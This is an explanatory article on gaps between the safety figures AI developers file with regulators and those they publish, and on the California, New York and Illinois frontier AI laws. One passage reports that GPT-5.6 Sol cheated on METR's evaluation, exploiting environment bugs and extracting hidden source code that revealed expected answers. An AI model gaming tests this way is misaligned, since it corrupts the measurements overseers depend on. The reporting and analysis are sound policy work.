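# Consistency between what AI developers report to regulators and what they publish

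## What it means for a public figure to match a filed one

Here, a *filing* is any document or figure that an AI developer must give to a regulator, either by law or under a code it has signed, whether or not the public can see it. A *public disclosure* is anything the developer publishes about its models or its business, such as an announcement, a share prospectus or a system card (a public report on a model, usually with the results of safety tests). Filings and public disclosures may each include a figure for the same thing, such as how often a model completes a dangerous task, how much electricity it uses or how much money it earns.

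A public figure and a filed one can differ without either being false, because each depends on the choice of test, model version, number of tries and counting method. Lawmakers can respond by prescribing how the figure is calculated, requiring companies to explain the difference, publishing the filing, or forbidding companies to mislead.

### One test, sixteen figures

In a hypothetical case, a developer builds a test of 200 computer-intrusion tasks to find out whether its new model could help an attacker. The developer must make four decisions before it has a result.

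A developer can give the model one attempt at each task, or give it ten and count the task as solved if any attempt works. It can leave on the model's safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) or switch them off to see what the model could do for an attacker who got around them. It can test the version it will release or an earlier snapshot. Some runs will be invalid because the test software crashes or the answer gets cut off, and the developer can score these as failures or drop them from the total.

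Four choices with two options each allow sixteen figures. Here are eight of them.

| Version | Safeguards | Attempts per task | Invalid runs | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Off | 1 | Failures | 48 of 200 | 24% |
| Release | Off | 1 | Dropped | 48 of 170 | 28.2% |
| Release | Off | 10 | Failures | 96 of 200 | 48% |
| Release | Off | 10 | Dropped | 96 of 192 | 50% |
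| Release | On | 1 | Failures | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Release | On | 10 | Failures | 18 of 200 | 9% |
| Earlier | Off | 1 | Failures | 36 of 200 | 18% |
| Earlier | Off | 10 | Failures | 70 of 200 | 35% |

With the safeguards off, 30 of the 200 single attempts broke down, leaving 170 tasks. With ten attempts per task, only eight tasks had no working run, leaving 192. If the developer files 50% with the regulator and publishes 3% in its system card, both figures are true.

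A reader of the system card could work out very little of this. Dropped runs can sometimes be detected. With 200 tasks, every success rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, so a published 28.2% would show that the total was not 200. But a reader could not detect dropped runs from a published 50%, or from 28.2% rounded to 28%. Readers also cannot tell how many attempts were allowed unless the developer states it, and they cannot convert a single-attempt rate into a ten-attempt rate. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 24% chance per attempt would give 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%, over ten attempts. The table's figure is much lower, at 48%, because test sets usually mix tasks that a model nearly always solves with tasks that it never solves. Readers cannot tell from a low score whether the safeguards were on, since a weak model and a well-guarded one can both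 score 3%.

A shared model name is not enough to show that a public figure and a filed one describe the same version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, covers a new version of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's chatbot. The July version stayed in use under the same name in Codex, the company's coding product, so the card distinguishes the two by month.

Real gaps can be as wide as the invented ones. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks (standard test sets) on ten models and found that a single choice in the testing procedure could move a score by more than 80 percentage points. In one case, the test software cut Qwen3.6 off at its first line break. The model reasons before it answers, so it was cut off before it reached an answer and returned nothing. Letting it finish and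 separating the answer from the reasoning recovered 85.9 points. Another fault, which they label denominator inflation, opened a gap of up to 99.8 points. These are extreme cases, and typical effects can be much smaller. For example, the choice of program for extracting the model's answer moved one score by 79.7 points, but moved the median affected model's score by only 1.3.

Outside cybersecurity, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report on training an open model, notes that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 on one benchmark in a report by Nvidia but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard.

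### METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

A measurement from June 2026 depends on just one such choice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol before its July release. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

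GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how cheating attempts were scored. METR's standard method, which counts them as failures, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

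The choice also affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR is not a regulator, and it published all three values together. But a company could have filed 11.3 hours with a regulator, advertised 270, and cited the same runs for both.

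Conclusions stated in words can differ in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the model does not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded that the model does not meet the higher "Critical" threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, but METR's does not confirm OpenAI's, which is the stronger claim.

### Four kinds of rule

The rules below run from the strictest to the loosest, judged by how tightly each one binds the published number.

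A *same-calculation rule* requires a published figure to use the same definition, data and method as the filed one. In the invented case, the developer filed 50%, so if it publishes a success rate for that test, it must publish 50%. The published figure must therefore treat attempts, safeguards, version and invalid runs as the filed one does. The rule doesn't ensure that the filed figure is a good one. A developer that files 3% may also publish 3%, leaving the regulator and the public equally badly informed. The rule also allows a developer to publish no number and write that it tested the model thoroughly.

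Under a *reconciliation rule* the developer may publish its 3%, provided that it also gives the 50% and the steps between them. The US rule on company-defined financial figures, Regulation G, takes this approach. The steps here would be:

- counting the eight dropped tasks as failures takes 50% to 48%;
- allowing one attempt instead of ten takes 48% to 24%;
- switching the safeguards on takes 24% to 3%.

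A reader now has both figures and the reasons for the gap, but how much of the gap each reason explains depends on the order of the steps. Here the safeguards account for 21 points because they are switched on after the number of attempts is cut. If they were switched on first, they would account for 39 points (from 48% to 9%), leaving only 6 for the attempts. A developer that wants to show off its safeguards will prefer to switch them on first, and can do so unless the rule specifies an order.

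A *same-document rule* requires the developer to publish the text it gave the regulator, with permitted redactions, but lets it calculate figures differently elsewhere. Anyone who opens the filing can find the 50% figure and possibly the method, though the redactions may cover the number or the conditions that explain it. The announcement that most people read can still lead with 3%. How much the public learns depends on who reads the filing and how much is redacted. In the European Union, this question arises for the Model Reports that signatories of a code of practice give to the AI Office. The public may well learn more from a same-document rule that permits few redactions than from a same-calculation rule, even though the same-document rule constrains the published number less.

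A *ban on misleading statements* forbids materially false or misleading statements without prescribing a method. If a developer filed a 50% success rate, publicly stating "The model cannot carry out intrusions" would probably break the ban, and the filing would be evidence. Stating "With its safeguards on, the model solved 3% of tasks at the first attempt" probably would not. Cases between these two leave much room for argument over how a reasonable reader would understand the words. While the filing stays confidential, only the regulator can compare it with the public statement.

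Lawyers already advise companies on this last kind of exposure. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn that the records required by new state laws, some public and some for regulators only, give plaintiffs something to compare with a company's other statements. Their survey of those laws describes New York's ban on false or misleading reports to the regulator, but no duty to calculate published safety results in the same way as filed ones. In one of their examples, a company's transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, and its chief executive then tells investors that the reporting system covers everything customers build on those models.

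They advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public, because a court is less likely to measure it against a statutory definition. This is sensible for the client but worse for the reader, because a developer that followed the advice would replace the 3% figure with a statement about its "strong commitment to safety", a phrase that courts often dismiss as too vague for anyone to rely on.

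### Selective reporting

*Selective reporting* means choosing which results, or which ways of calculating them, to publish based on what they show. It takes several forms, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent another.

Suppose the developer also ran a second test, of 60 tasks, and the model solved 45 of them. If neither the filing nor the system card mentions it, that is an *omitted test*. A same-calculation rule wouldn't help, because it applies to a filed figure and a published one, and this test has neither. A reconciliation rule needs an official figure to start from, and a same-document rule publishes only what the document contains. A ban on misleading statements might apply, but only after a whistleblower or a court order had revealed the test. A duty to list every test run, or to register each test before running it, would address the omission directly.

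Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer left out a test result or never ran the test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) covers two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, whose developers report no score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test. The public record does not show whether they never ran it or ran it and withheld the score.

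An *omitted result* is narrower. The system card names the 200-task test and gives the score with safeguards on, but leaves out the runs with safeguards off. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, lists this as an existing problem because a model can look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way round its safeguards. The standard asks developers to state which safeguards were active, which version they tested, how they sampled the answers and how many times they ran the test. It also asks for the results under alternative conditions, or a statement that nobody tried any. A developer that followed it would have to reveal most of the choices in the table above.

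With a *changed method*, the developer planned to use ten attempts, saw a result of 50%, and reported single-attempt results instead. Consistency rules work best in this case, as long as the filing preserves the original method. Not every change is self-serving. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's conversion of a multiple-choice biology test into open-ended questions, which the company said made the test harder and more realistic. Readers need to know that the method changed and why.

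*Changed emphasis* keeps every figure but puts the favourable one first, with 3% in the summary and 50% in an appendix, for example. A same-document rule does not prevent this, and a reconciliation rule does so only if the official figure must appear next to the company's own. Companies can also change the emphasis when they compare their models with others. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, where the testing conditions may have differed. Copying scores is sometimes unavoidable because a developer cannot run every rival's model, but it lets a company compare its own best figure with a rival's ordinary one.

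### Deferral

A law can establish a duty to file long before there is any filing to compare with a published figure. This happens through *deferral*, in which a legislature or regulator postpones the duty or its enforcement, or accepts compliance with another regime instead.

The simplest form is a *late start*. New York's amended law on frontier models takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pao and colleagues. If the invented developer released its model nine months before such a law took effect, there would be no filed figure to compare with its published 3% during that time. Under a *grace period before enforcement*, the developer must file straight away, but the authority cannot yet punish it for a missing or incorrect filing. Careful companies will comply anyway, so the delay mostly benefits less careful ones.

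*Permitted late filing* means that a developer may file the document some weeks after the release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is dated 9 July 2026, and an update put a second GPT-5.6 Sol into service four weeks later, on 6 August. If the allowance is 60 days, a filing about "GPT-5.6 Sol" could describe the second version rather than the one the original card covered.

Finally, a regulator may *accept another regime's filing*. Suppose the other authority asks for single attempts and counts invalid runs as failures. The form filed there then gives 24%, and the regulator that accepts it has no 50% figure on file. The published figure must then match a number that this regulator did not define.

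### The case for consistency rules, and the objections

The plainest argument for having a rule is that readers cannot do the checking themselves. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings on average and the developers none. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In about half of the 181 groups of results where several organizations had reported the same metric, the results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Because all of these results are public, they cannot show how often filings and public disclosures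 disagree, but they do show that a disagreement would be hard to spot from outside.

Another argument for consistency concerns incentives. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) grants that developers have reasons to disclose selectively, but argues that this will be harder to sustain if several documents have to agree. It is discussing model cards, usage policies and licences, and nobody has tested its prediction on AI filings. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly for reporting to governments, on the grounds that officials cannot set sensible rules without accurate information and that outside scrutiny gives less careful developers a reason to spend more on safety. But if the published figure differs from the filed one, outside experts end up arguing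 about 3% while the regulator acts on 50%.

A public figure can match a filed one exactly and still be false, because both may come from the same rigged test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, as a warning to the AI industry.

Companies are likely to raise confidentiality as their first objection, since a filing may describe training methods or unreleased models that competitors would like to know about. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending commercially sensitive material only to government. Confidentiality is a strong objection to a broad same-document rule but a weak one to the other three rules, because a success rate and the conditions under which it was measured reveal little about how the company built the model.

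Hazardous details call for more care because a biological test may contain the instructions it is meant to keep from people who would misuse them. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold such details if they show them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report. That body may not be fully independent, however. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An attestation on those terms has some value, but less than one from a body whose conclusions the developer cannot block.

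The cost of reconciling two figures depends on whether stored answers can be rescored or new ones must be generated, a distinction drawn by Berriche and colleagues. In the invented test, ten attempts at 200 tasks make 2,000 runs. Those runs can be rescored to produce the single-attempt figure and to treat invalid runs either way. Changing the safeguards or the version requires new runs, so producing all sixteen figures takes four batches, or 8,000 runs. A reconciliation rule that covered only attempts and invalid runs would therefore cost very little, but one that covered everything might cost much more for long tasks on an expensive model.

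Another objection is that regulation could freeze immature testing methods in place. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that many assumptions behind today's safety tests cannot yet be justified, including the assumption that testers have drawn out everything a model can do on its own. If a law had made METR's standard scoring a fixed definition, the official figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would be 11.3 hours, a number that METR itself does not trust. This is a good objection to a law that prescribes the test, but a much weaker one to a rule that lets developers choose and revise their methods as long as they use the same method for regulators and the public. Such a rule is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers publish their assumptions and defend them before outside experts.

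The hardest objection is that a legal duty to disclose results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, as Kolt and colleagues warn. A stricter matching rule could make this worse, because developers would also have to publish any awkward figures they filed. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from what they report, together with penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting. It is uncertain whether these measures would be enough to get the 60-task test run and reported.

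## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful AI models publish some safety documents and file others with the state. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it is the only one already in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common template behind all three, and long passages of the statutes match almost word for word.

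None of the three laws requires a developer to calculate the safety results it publishes in the same way as those it files with regulators, or to show how to get from one to the other. All three ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires the filed and published documents to be the same, but only for an outside auditor's report, not the developer's own test results.

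### What the public gets and what the state gets

The laws apply to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the relevant duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Document | Content | Audience | Timing | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | How a large developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Public, with redactions |
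| Transparency report | Basic facts about a model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and results | Public | At or before release | Public, with redactions |
| Internal-use summary | Summary of risk assessments for models a large developer uses itself | State | Every three months, or on another agreed or chosen schedule | Confidential |
| Incident report | Date, short description and why the incident qualifies | State | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Confidential |
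| Audit report (Illinois only) | Whether a large developer has complied | State and public | Yearly, from 2028 | Public, with redactions |

All of these documents concern *catastrophic risk*, which the laws define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

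The transparency report comes closest to a published safety result. In it, a large developer must summarize the assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can publish this information in a system card. But the laws do not define a result, so a developer could give a percentage, a risk level or a sentence. According to the unofficial text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, California's legislature found a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". However, the duties that follow include no standard test or scoring method. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written before the final vote, notes that developers need only describe whether and how they assess and manage these risks, with no particular standards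 for the disclosures.

Under SB 53, a large developer must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It does not have to send the assessment itself, and the summary need not contain a number. A hypothetical developer that measured 50% with safeguards off and published 3% with them on could tell the state that internal testing found "elevated but manageable" cyber risk. No one would then have a filed figure to compare with the 3%.

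Even if both documents contain numbers, the transparency report covers a model that outsiders can use, while the internal-use summary covers the risks of using a model inside the company. Engineers may work with a model for months before its release, without the filters that customers will have. In that case, 50% is the right figure for the internal risk and 3% may be a fair one for the public product. A gap between the two documents is therefore not evidence of anything by itself. Anyone comparing them needs to know which version of the model and which safeguards each one describes, and the laws do not require developers to state this in either document.

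Incident reports are harder for the public to compare with what companies publish. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests and publish only a yearly summary that aggregates the incidents and omits company names. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Readers of these summaries could not tell if a company described an incident one way on its blog and another way to the state.

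### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its ..." or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large frontier developers from misleading about their "implementation of, or compliance with," their published frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

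The bans extend beyond the documents that the act requires. A false statement in a press release, a conference talk, a chief executive's interview or a confidential filing can break them, because the text doesn't depend on who hears the statement. The bans are much narrower in subject matter. They don't cover false claims about a model's electricity use, a company's revenue or most everyday harms.

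These rules might not cover even a misleading cybersecurity score. The hypothetical developer built its test to find out whether its model could help an attacker. Under SB 53, expert help to a human counts as a catastrophic risk only if it concerns a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the 200 tasks measure how well the model assists a person who stays in charge, the developer could reasonably argue that its score isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

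Suppose instead that the model attempts the tasks alone, and that successful attacks of this kind could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer's confidential summary gives the 50% figure, while its system card uses the gentler method. Whether the ban applies to the system card depends mostly on the wording of the sentence that contains the number.

A developer can probably publish the 3% score safely if it includes the test conditions, but probably can't flatly deny that the model has any intrusion ability. "The model solved 3% of our intrusion tasks" is harder to judge when it appears without mention of safeguards or attempts. The sentence is true, but a reader would probably take the number as a measure of what the model can do. California's attorney general would have to show that omitting the conditions made the sentence misleading and that the difference was material.

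The developer would then turn to the good-faith exception, which requires the statement to have been both reasonable and made in good faith. It might argue that 3% was the relevant figure because customers only ever use the model with its safeguards on. That is a plausible argument for reasonableness, but the confidential summary counts against good faith, because it proves that the company had the 50% figure when it chose to publish 3%. A cautious company may conclude that it should keep numbers out of its filings.

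The attorney general would have a better basis for a case under the ban on misleading statements about a company's own framework. If the company promised in its framework to test models with safeguards off and allow ten attempts per task, a card that presents 3% as the result of that assessment would be false, and the error would be easy to check. The transparency report would also be incomplete without the 50% result, because it must summarize the results of assessments made under the framework. The company would therefore have violated its duty to publish a compliant report even if no sentence in the report was misleading.

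SB 53 comes closest to making public and filed results agree, but it lets each developer write its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't have to state how many attempts a test allows or whether safeguards are on during testing. A developer that writes a more precise framework therefore takes on more obligations. A developer that dislikes a result can also change the framework before the next test, provided that it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. This puts a change of method on the record only if the old framework was specific enough to reveal it.

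### How internal-use assessments became confidential

According to the committee analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have included assessments of internally used models in the public disclosures. Late amendments replaced these with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the filings. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

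The committee attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended, and Anthropic supported it. The amendments had gone into print only days before the hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

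Before the change, an outsider could have compared what a company found about its internal models with what it published about its released ones. Now only state officials can. In the act, the legislature defended this by saying that internal-use assessments may contain information that would threaten public safety if disclosed. That is a sound reason to remove dangerous details but a weaker one to withhold whole summaries, because SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity, trade secrets and national security. A better defence may be that companies would write franker summaries for officials than for the public, but SB 53 requires so little content that a company can give officials an uninformative summary too.

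The smaller penalty also weakens the ban. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer, whereas the old maximum would have been 2%. It is a far smaller share of revenue for the leading developers. Fines apply per violation, so a company that repeated a misleading claim in many places could owe more, though a court might treat the repetitions as one violation.

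Another amendment removed contractors from the act's whistleblower protections. The act still protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who can report violations to the attorney general. These employees are among the few people likely to have read both the system card and the confidential summary. A contractor who ran the 200-task test might also know about the 50% figure, but the act would not protect them if they reported it.

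The committee analysis borrows a comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer and said otherwise in public. It presents upfront disclosure as a way to prevent AI developers from doing the same. This reasoning fits SB 53's transparency reports quite well, but not its amended treatment of internal-use assessments, because comparing what a developer knows internally with what it publishes now depends on a small number of officials.

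SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made the same developer records available in redacted form to both the public and the attorney general, who could have requested unredacted copies. SB 53 instead creates separate documents for each audience.

### What New York adds

According to the National Law Review, New York's RAISE Act as originally signed prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in documents produced under the act. An amending bill, S8828, replaced that text with California's wording (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

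The original might have worked better against the bare claim that "the model solved 3% of our intrusion tasks", which omits the safeguards and the number of attempts. Because the original named omissions, prosecutors would not have had to argue about whether an omission can make a statement misleading, but they would have had to prove that the company knew what it was doing. The replacement removes the need to prove knowledge and extends to interviews and announcements, but it drops the word "omissions" and includes the good-faith exception.

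The current version mostly follows California's law but has a few stricter terms. Developers must describe their frameworks "in detail" and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. A dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, receives the filings.

New York's office may also send the confidential internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 has a similar provision for incident reports and employees' reports, but not for internal-use summaries. California's attorney general can sue over a misleading system card but doesn't directly receive these summaries, which are the documents most likely to contradict it. The attorney general may have other ways to obtain them, but SB 53 has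 no express procedure for sharing them.

New York has a separate rule against false information in the *disclosure statement* that every large frontier developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The office can impose a penalty itself after notice and a hearing. It need not show that the falsehood was material, and the rule has no good-faith exception. But the listed contents of the statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so a false test score would break the rule only if the office had asked for test scores in the statement.

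The office could conceivably ask for the main result of each risk assessment and the conditions behind it, because the act lets it decide the form of the disclosure statement and requires developers to include whatever information it requests. New York would then have a figure on file that a strict rule requires to be true, but the developer could still publish a different true figure. A company might also object that the legislature intended a registration form, not a safety report, and the surrounding list of names and addresses would support that objection.

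Pao and colleagues describe a ban on false reports to the regulator. For safety matters, this has to come from the general ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, since the disclosure statement deals with ownership and contacts. The general ban covers a false internal-use summary even though only the state reads it. It requires the filing to be accurate, but not to match what the company publishes.

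### Illinois's independent audits

The Illinois Senate passed the state's law by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law copies most of the California template but adds the independent audits that California dropped.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the findings.

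The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess its internal controls, and set out the audit's methods and the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, redacted where appropriate, with a high-level summary. It must send the redacted report to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

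This is a same-document rule because the state and the public receive the same text. If the auditor found that the company's transparency report left out a required result, the company couldn't show officials that finding and publish a version without it. It could still add a flattering summary at the top, which most readers would see first.

The document doesn't have to contain the developer's test results. An auditor could write that the company "substantially complied" with its duty to summarize its assessments, without repeating the 50% or 3% figures. Developers can also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A reader might therefore learn that a capability score was removed, but not what it was.

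The act also gives state officials surprisingly limited access to audit reports. They can request access, but the act grants it "with redactions". The legislature evidently expected the state to receive some unredacted reports, because Illinois's public-records exemption covers any that the state holds. However, the audit provisions do not clearly give officials the right to demand an unredacted report.

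The auditor has much better access. It can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. And it checks compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summary and the ban on misleading statements. In the invented case, it could compare:

- the 3% in the system card with the records of the runs that produced it;
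- the system card with the confidential internal-use summary;
- the tests that the framework promised with the tests that the company ran;
- the redacted passages with the reasons given for removing them.

The public can make only one of these comparisons, a rough check of the framework against the system card. An auditor might also discover the unreported second test of 60 tasks. If the developer ran that test under its framework, omitting the result from the transparency report would be a compliance problem.

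An auditor that finds 50% in one place and 3% in another has not necessarily found a violation. Under the act, the auditor assesses whether the company complied, and no provision requires the two figures to match. The auditor would have to judge whether the public statement was misleading, which is a legal question as much as a technical one. If each figure is accurate on its own terms, the auditor may well leave the discrepancy out of its report.

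Working conditions could also limit what an auditor can check. To protect its secrets, a developer may require the auditor to review material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor can probably compare two documents under those conditions, but rescoring 2,000 stored runs to see how a 50% success rate becomes 24% would be much harder unless the developer provided the computers and the time.

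Even so, the audits fill a gap. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. It likens SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves others to judge it. The comparison is useful but limited, because financial auditors check figures against detailed accounting rules, while an AI auditor in Illinois will check a framework that the company wrote, using tests that the company chose.

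Illinois requires large developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, to make it easier to verify claims about models. If companies included the model version, safeguards, number of attempts and treatment of invalid runs as separate fields, researchers could detect many changes in method automatically. The act doesn't specify any such fields, though, and without the test conditions, a machine-readable result is no more informative than a printed one.

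### Who can enforce the laws

In each state, the attorney general sues for the main penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply when a developer fails to publish or file a compliant document, fails to report an incident, breaks the ban on misleading statements, or fails to follow its own framework. Illinois also penalizes developers that fail to have an audit.

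The New York and Illinois acts rule out a *private right of action*, meaning that a customer, investor or competitor cannot sue a developer for violating them. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees if they win. Members of the public in all three states can report safety incidents but cannot use these acts to sue a company over a misleading system card.

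All three acts leave duties under other laws intact, so private lawsuits could still arise under those laws. For example, an investor might sue under securities law and use a published framework or transparency report as evidence. The confidential summary would be much harder to obtain.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, including those with revenue below $500 million. But the penalty provisions in all three acts cover only large developers, so the acts set no fine for smaller ones that break the ban.

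Enforcement of the ban will depend heavily on officials noticing discrepancies. In California, only Office of Emergency Services staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries, and the act does not instruct them to compare the summaries with system cards. A company's employees may be quicker to spot a problem. SB 53 requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects reports to the attorney general. New York's financial regulator routinely compares documents from the companies it supervises, so its new office may be better at this task than an emergency agency, though this is only a guess until the office has received some filings.

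### Late starts, flexible schedules and federal substitutes

New York amended its law after it was signed and set a start date of January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the later date as giving developers more time to prepare. Until then, New York receives no internal-use summaries.

In Illinois, large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also separates the law's effective date from the later start of the audits. The law sets no later start date for transparency reports, so in 2027 they must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, California's SB 53 fills this gap for the developers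 it covers, because they will already have a framework.

Developers also have some control over when they file. The standard interval for internal-use summaries is three months, but SB 53 lets the developer specify "another reasonable schedule" as long as it informs the state in writing. In New York, the developer may request a different schedule but needs the office's agreement. The Illinois law lets the developer specify a schedule but mentions the agency's agreement only after the reference to written updates, so it is unclear whether the agency can refuse the schedule itself.

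Models change quickly, so even a quarterly summary may arrive after the company has replaced the model described in its system card. OpenAI's two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came a month apart. If the state accepted a yearly schedule as reasonable, an official could be comparing a summary of several internal models with system cards for products that customers no longer use.

All three states would also accept compliance with federal rules instead of their own, to different degrees. In California and New York, this applies only to reporting critical safety incidents. The state must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements at least roughly as strict. A developer can then follow the federal rule, but breaking it violates the state act. The transparency report requirement and the ban on misleading statements still apply.

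As an additional safeguard, New York requires developers to send its office copies of their federal incident reports at the same time as they send them to federal authorities. California's version has no such provision, so if the state accepted a federal regime, it might have no incident report of its own to compare with a company's public account.

Illinois goes further by letting a developer that follows a designated federal regime count as complying with the entire act, to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. The regime must include independent audits substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, but it does not have to provide for incident reporting to the state. It is unclear whether a federal audit with a confidential report would qualify. If it did, Illinois could keep the audit requirement but lose the publication duty that makes it a same-document rule. None of these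 provisions lets a developer substitute compliance with another state's law.

Congress could go further and override the state laws directly. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. The effect on consistency would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal act that required audits and publication could give readers nationwide what Illinois plans to provide from 2028. An act that blocked state rules on frontier safety without replacing them would remove both the confidential summaries and the duty to publish, leaving no state filings to compare with developers' voluntary system cards.

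## California's case against OpenAI

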